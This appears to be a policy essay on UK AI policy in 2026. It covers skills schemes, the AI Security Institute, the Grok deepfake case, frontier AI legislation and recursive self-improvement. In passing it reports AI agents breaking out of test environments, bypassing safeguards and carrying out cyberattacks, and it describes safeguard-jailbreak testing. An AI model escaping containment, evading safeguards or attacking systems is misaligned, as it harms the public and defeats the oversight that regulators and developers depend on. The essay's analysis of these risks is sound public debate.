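TechLocal, the £27 million scheme Kendall announced in the speech, is for people who want a job in technology. Businesses and education providers had to compete for the money, which will last four years. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *New £27m TechLocal scheme offers funding to boost tech skills & jobs* gives 4 February 2026 as the opening date for two competitions. They fund local projects that match people with technology jobs, and colleges and universities that develop AI degrees and graduate traineeships, respectively.

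The government expects TechLocal to help employers "fill or create up to 1,000 tech jobs". A job would do more for the person who gets it than a training badge could, but filling an existing vacancy does not add a job to the economy. Even if all 1,000 jobs were new, there would be one for every 10,000 people in the training target.

The government also has a new apprenticeship for "AI and automation practitioners", who help businesses choose and adopt AI tools. It is at Level 4, roughly equivalent to the first year of a degree. Officials approved it in December 2025, and 500 people had started by April 2026, nearly all after January, according to UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026).

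That is a quick start, but 86% of the apprentices had already worked for their employer for more than a year, and only about 70 were recent recruits. So far, the apprenticeship mainly retrains existing staff. This suits Kendall's aim of faster adoption, because these people know the business and can see where AI would help, but it does little for the school leavers and graduates who are finding it harder to get a first job.

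Small firms may also get help from the bank Lloyds, which said in December that it would fund 500 AI apprenticeships for them over two years (EconoTimes, *Lloyds to Fund 500 AI Skills Apprenticeships for Small UK Businesses*, 2026). The money will come from the levy that large employers pay towards training.

The summer AI bootcamps that Kendall announced in June target young people more directly. School leavers with few or no qualifications take a free course in basic AI skills and are guaranteed an apprenticeship if they complete it. The pilot covers five areas of Lancashire and Greater Manchester. Kendall said the scheme would go nationwide the following year, but UKTN's *UK government launches over £200m of tech initiatives to boost AI skills* (2026) reports that this depends on the pilot's success. The guarantee is the best part of the design because it gives teenagers a reason to finish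 the course and a job where they can use what they learned.

### The Barnsley pilots

Barnsley in South Yorkshire, the government's test town for AI since February 2026, has a more practical kind of training. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) announced four projects on 3 November, which share just over £800,000:

- Barnsley College will take mobile training units to hospital and social care staff.
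- Atheni will teach 140 people, most of them 40 or older, at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms.
- Fossu will work with 100 residents, including women returning to work and young people, on problems that local businesses want to solve.
- Optimise Cyber Solutions will help 20 small businesses adopt AI safely.

Unlike a general course, Atheni's project will have learners use AI with their own company's documents to prepare quotes, tenders and safety paperwork. Builders and manufacturers who think AI is irrelevant to them are more likely to change their minds after it has saved them an evening of paperwork than after watching a video about prompts.

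Barnsley Tech Town's £800,000 AI skills fund awarded its money later than planned. Officials had expected to choose the projects by the summer, according to the UK government's *Faster care for patients, less admin for NHS staff* (2026). When the fund opened in July, the date had moved to September, according to UKTN's *Barnsley Tech Town’s £800k AI skills fund opens for applications* (2026). The awards came two months after that, so there are no results yet.

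Two other schemes in the town are for people looking for work. Since September, jobcentres have been able to refer people to a pilot that teaches them to use AI for job applications and interview practice. The second scheme, the AI Career Launchpad, is worth more than £400,000 and will combine six months of training with paid work placements. Barnsley College will run it, and the first learners should start in early 2027. Other colleges will be able to use the curriculum for free.

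Training of this kind is hard to expand because of its cost. If the four November projects reach 1,000 people between them, which may be generous, they will cost about £800 per person. At that price, training 10 million people would cost £8 billion, and no minister has proposed spending close to that much. But DSIT assumed that a trained worker would produce an extra £770 a year, so if the Barnsley projects achieve even that modest gain, they will pay for themselves in little more than a year. The government should measure what the learners do differently at work, because a good result would justify spending much more.

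### Paying employers to train

The Learning and Work Institute, an adult education research body, wants employers to do more of the training. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026) puts the possible gain from AI at up to £80 billion by 2035, but finds that most firms use it only lightly. A quarter of large firms use AI extensively, compared with 11% of small ones, and 26% of small organisations don't use it at all.

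The institute asks the government to give employers better information about the skills they need and stronger incentives to invest in training, to improve managers' skills, and to make technical qualifications easier to update. Its main incentive would be a Skills Tax Credit, according to Woollacott's *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* (2026). Such a credit lets a company subtract part of its training spending from its tax bill.

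A tax credit would reach far more firms than the Barnsley fund, and managers could choose training that fits their own work. It would also pay some companies for training they had already planned, and large firms with accountants would find it easiest to claim. The evidence that it would raise AI use is weak, since Bick and colleagues found that encouragement and tools from employers mattered more than training.

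That finding supports the institute's proposal on managers, which has had less attention than the tax credit. A manager who understands AI can decide which tools to buy and give staff time to experiment with them. In a small firm the manager is often the owner, and Enterprise Nation's survey of 1,320 small businesses suggests that the government will struggle to reach owners directly. Only 22% would turn to the government for advice about technology, and most would ask their accountant first. The professional body for chartered accountants joined AI Skills Boost in June, and it may help small firms more than another technology company offering a course would.

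## Safety, regulation and what the speech left out

Kendall's adoption target depended on trust, because people who think AI is dangerous are unlikely to use it. But she did not propose a law on frontier AI at Bloomberg, and the official text of the speech does not mention the risk that people could lose control of AI. Ten months later, Burnham told MPs that this risk was urgent. On the same day, Kendall published an essay that put human control first, but neither promised legislation.

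### What Kendall meant by safe

Kendall wanted Britain to set the standards for how people use AI, helped by its "pragmatic" regulation and the AI Security Institute. She did not say who would write the standards or whether companies would have to follow them.

Kendall said "safe" or "safely" three times in the speech, twice in passages about removing regulations. Her only example of the government restraining a company was the dispute over Grok.

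### The AI Security Institute

Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023, around the time of its international summit on AI at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Labour changed the name to stress crime and national security. More than 100 technical specialists work there, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Its budget was about £66 million a year before the October Budget, which gave it an extra £120 million, nearly two years of funding at the old rate.

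The staff measure how well a model does on difficult tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. They might also see how much it could help a beginner with the steps of making a biological weapon. They attack the model's safeguards by trying to make it answer requests it should refuse. In the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, models completed about half of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. The testers had also found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, although newer systems took much longer.

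A year later, two OpenAI tools had beaten the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

The institute is a research body that tests new models early under voluntary agreements, which companies can end. If its testers find a serious fault, they can tell the company and warn ministers, but they can't delay the release or fine anyone. The American request that companies withhold new models from the institute is a serious threat to its work because Britain has no legal right to insist on access.

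A company may show more to scientists who can't punish it, and Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear the institute could lose its early access if a new regulator is created. But a government can separate investigation from regulation. In British aviation, one body investigates crashes and another licenses airlines, and the crash investigators still have a legal right to the evidence.

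### How the Grok dispute went

Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI and built into X, his social network. From late December 2025, users replied to photographs of women and asked Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and it posted the altered pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group was not a neutral source, as it had already fought X in court, but even a tenth of its estimate would be a large amount of abuse.

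Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and online safety, contacted X on 5 January. Four days later X limited the public image feature to paying subscribers. Downing Street called this insulting to victims, and Kendall said she would support Ofcom if it decided to have X blocked in Britain.

On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will see illegal content, and to take it down quickly when they find it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to block the service. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users, and would block such images in countries where they were illegal.

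Two weeks before the Bloomberg speech, the government had therefore got most of what it had asked for, although Ofcom's investigation was still open. Narayan later said that ministers had stood up to "the richest man in the world" and had seen the British position "upheld in practice" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). But in February Reuters reported that its journalists could still get Grok to produce sexualised pictures from photographs of themselves and colleagues in most of their attempts, even after telling it that the person had not consented.

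Kendall told her audience that the deepfakes were "against British law". That was true of any indecent image of a child and of sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent, but creating such an image of an adult without consent became an offence only in early February, about a week after she spoke. Parliament had passed that offence in 2025, but ministers had not brought it into force, and they did so sooner because of the scandal.

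The case also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act, which Parliament wrote mainly for content that users share with one another. An image that a chatbot makes privately for one person can fall outside the Act, so Ofcom could investigate X but not image generation in the separate Grok app. In February Starmer promised to extend the Act's illegal content duties to every chatbot.

### Relaxing rules for a trial

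The Regulatory Innovation Office, which Kendall praised for speeding up British inventions, dates from October 2024. Its chair is Lord Willetts, a former Conservative science minister. It can't overrule a regulator, so it finds rules that are holding up a product and presses the bodies responsible to agree on a solution.

Kendall gave two examples of the office's work: street-sweeping robots in Milton Keynes and drones that carry blood for Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London. The drones began flying in November 2024, a month after the office opened, so the aviation regulator had probably done most of the work before then.

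The AI Growth Lab, which DSIT proposed in October 2025 as a regulatory sandbox for the whole economy, would go further. Britain already had sandboxes for particular sectors, starting with one for financial firms in 2016, but a regulator running a sandbox can only relax rules that it controls. If an Act of Parliament requires a human professional to make a decision, a regulator can't let a company's software make it instead. DSIT wanted Parliament to let the government suspend or change such requirements for a limited time. If a trial went well, ministers could make the change permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines much less closely than a bill.

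DSIT suggested starting with areas such as healthcare, professional services, transport and robots in factories. Companies would need a licence for each trial, and officials could stop the trial and fine a company that broke the terms. DSIT also proposed that trials leave existing rules on consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' rights and intellectual property unchanged.

These limits are reassuring but hard to apply. Many of the rules that slow the use of AI in hospitals exist for safety, so officials would have to decide which ones protect patients and which only assume that a human doctor is doing the task. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, doubted that its members needed exemptions. It wanted the government to explain how the existing rules apply to AI, for instance who is liable when a tool gives bad advice.

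When Kendall spoke of "establishing" the lab, DSIT had only just finished collecting evidence on the idea.

### The law that Labour had promised

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In that July's King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Kyle talked of turning the companies' voluntary promises on testing into legal duties. No bill had appeared by January 2026, and Kendall did not mention one at Bloomberg.

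In Britain, existing regulators apply their own rules to AI, so the data protection regulator deals with personal information in training data and the medicines regulator with software that diagnoses disease. This works fairly well for a product with one purpose but badly for a general model, because the same model may write adverts and search for weaknesses in a bank's software, and no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself.

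The position is much the same in December 2026. The closest thing to a new law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still going through Parliament. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the bill sets tougher security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and IT contractors. Organisations will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill regulates the potential victims of an AI-assisted attack and puts no duty on the company that built the model.

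Ministers may have wanted more from the bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that the government had tabled a clause giving it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Downing Street did not mention such a power when it described the bill five weeks later. If the clause does what Smith says, it would give Britain much of what a frontier AI law would contain.

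### Narayan's autumn

Several events put pressure on the government in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) recounts reports that agents built by American companies had carried out or attempted cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

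Narayan at first played this down. At Labour's conference he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He argued that the country lacked the power and data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". On 1 October he complained that Westminster was too gloomy about AI and asked for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (PoliticsHome, 2026, *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*).

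The copyright argument is poor. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train on its own material or on material it has licensed. One that does neither risks being sued by the owners, which is different from committing a crime. British copyright law also doesn't cover training abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any took place in Britain. The models that worry people are trained in the United States and China, so Narayan's ban doesn't affect them.

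Narayan sounded different on 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London. He said the country was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and that human beings must stay in charge of machines. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but put more weight on expertise. His model was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little until the state employed people who could enforce them, starting with four inspectors.

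The comparison is good, but it weakens the case for his policy. The Act of 1833 gave inspectors the right to enter any mill. The AI Security Institute has far more staff than the first inspectorate, but it can't carry out an inspection unless it is invited.

The measures that day were mostly defensive. Narayan told Parliament that the government would use frontier AI in its cyber defences and set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, including agents that act beyond their instructions. He added that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to judge the risks of their products. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presented these steps as protection for the public. They would help after something went wrong but do little to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

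### The committee's ten gaps

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave a much longer list of what was missing. The report agrees with Kendall that Britain must spread AI through the economy and that this won't happen unless people trust it. It says that trust has been damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards.

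The committee identified ten gaps in the rules, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to a model. Others concern what companies do before public release, including how they train models and use them internally. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for "irreversible release". Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall the copies.

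### Burnham at the Liaison Committee

Twelve days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. A cyberattack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. In reply to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

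Burnham's larger subject was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which builds another, with little or no human involvement. He had received a letter about it the day before from the AI Security Institute's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*) and had it published that afternoon.

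The letter says that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It also states a belief, qualified as "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It says there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems. Most important for policy, it warns that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may become available only "once it is already under way", according to the extracts in Self (2026), *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’*. A government could therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or act now against a danger that never comes.

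Burnham proposed four principles, which Downing Street calls guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham suggested they might work inside the companies. AI should be a force for good and be kept away from people who would misuse it.

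Burnham wants other countries to agree to these in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over as chair. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that he admitted the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027.

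Burnham's position had changed quickly. The journalist Shehab Khan recalled that Burnham once said he had to be persuaded to have a cabinet minister for AI at all. Khan objected to the four guardrails on the grounds that "Principles are not laws" (Khan, 2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*). The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions illustrates this, because the cyber bill does not cover government departments. Ministers have promised only to amend the bill so that they must review whether it should.

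Byrne said at the hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had written about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the companies were worried and wanted governments to intervene. Their worry may be sincere, but it doesn't settle who decides how much of an outside evaluation the public can read.

### Kendall's essay

Kendall published her own view, *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), on the morning of Burnham's appearance. She kept much of the Bloomberg argument, including the lesson from history about adoption and the link between AI and hard power, and still praised "our pragmatic system of regulation". But the essay's first policy section is headed "Humans must be in control", a subject she had left out in January.

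She noted that some experts expect recursive self-improvement within a few years or sooner, and asked the government to commit to the principle that humans will ultimately control AI. She did not object to AI helping to improve AI, as long as people stayed in the loop. Her practical demands are close to Burnham's, and both overlap with the committee's list:

| | Commons committee | Burnham | Kendall |
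|---|---|---|---|
| Checking safety claims | Independent verification, and statutory powers for access to models | Independent experts, perhaps inside the companies | Independent verification |
| Incidents | Mandatory reporting | Quick reporting by developers | Openness about serious incidents |
| When a system is unsafe | A "power to stop" | People can step in | "Mitigations" |
| Liability and whistleblowers | Both listed as gaps | Not among the four principles | Not among her demands |

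Kendall argued that regulating AI in Britain alone "will not work", because the most powerful models are American and Chinese, and an AI able to kill people in Britain could "just as easily do it from abroad". She wanted talks with allies to begin at once, without waiting for the summit.

She also criticised both governments, including the one she had served in, for not so far making AI a top priority. She asked for a named AI minister in every department, as there had been for Brexit, and a target for buying British technology. She doubted that Narayan could drive the work alone with DSIT gone.

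Kendall's argument about law holds for the danger she describes, because a British statute would not stop a system in a Californian laboratory from escaping its developers' control. But Parliament could still require any company that sells AI in Britain to meet three of her own demands, on transparency, verification and incidents.

### The argument in December

The government's policy is to seek international agreement before a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended this policy on the BBC on 6 December. He said it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also rejected a legal duty to have frontier models tested independently before release, fearing that companies would respond by keeping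 their best models out of Britain. He argued that the country depends on the most advanced American systems and already has regulators for each sector (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*).

Others had asked for more that week. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, wanted pre-release testing to become normal, and on the same BBC programme Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, called for a pause in AI training. Constantin also reports Byrne's reply to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

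The split does not follow party lines. Reynolds, Byrne and Kendall are all Labour MPs, and Byrne's committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

Britain already takes Byrne's approach to medicines. It can't control what a Swiss company makes in Basel, but the company needs a licence to sell it in Britain. The Grok case shows that this can work on an American technology company, since X changed its product within days of a formal investigation. But that case was fairly easy, because the pictures caused harm in Britain, X lost little by blocking them, and several other governments were complaining at the same time.

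Reynolds's fear would be reasonable if the law were stricter. Britain is a small part of the market, and a company that had to delay every release by months for British tests might launch elsewhere first. Companies have held some products back from the European Union, whose AI Act has put duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. But they have kept selling their main models there, which suggests moderate rules do not drive them away. The EU has far more customers than Britain, so it can demand more of them.

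A duty to report serious incidents would be the safest place to start. It would delay no release and would cost a careful company very little. Burnham and Kendall both already want the information, and ministers could use it to judge whether they need anything stronger. Reynolds did not address a problem with waiting for the G20. A compact among countries as far apart as the United States and China will probably be voluntary, so Britain would still need its own law to make companies comply.
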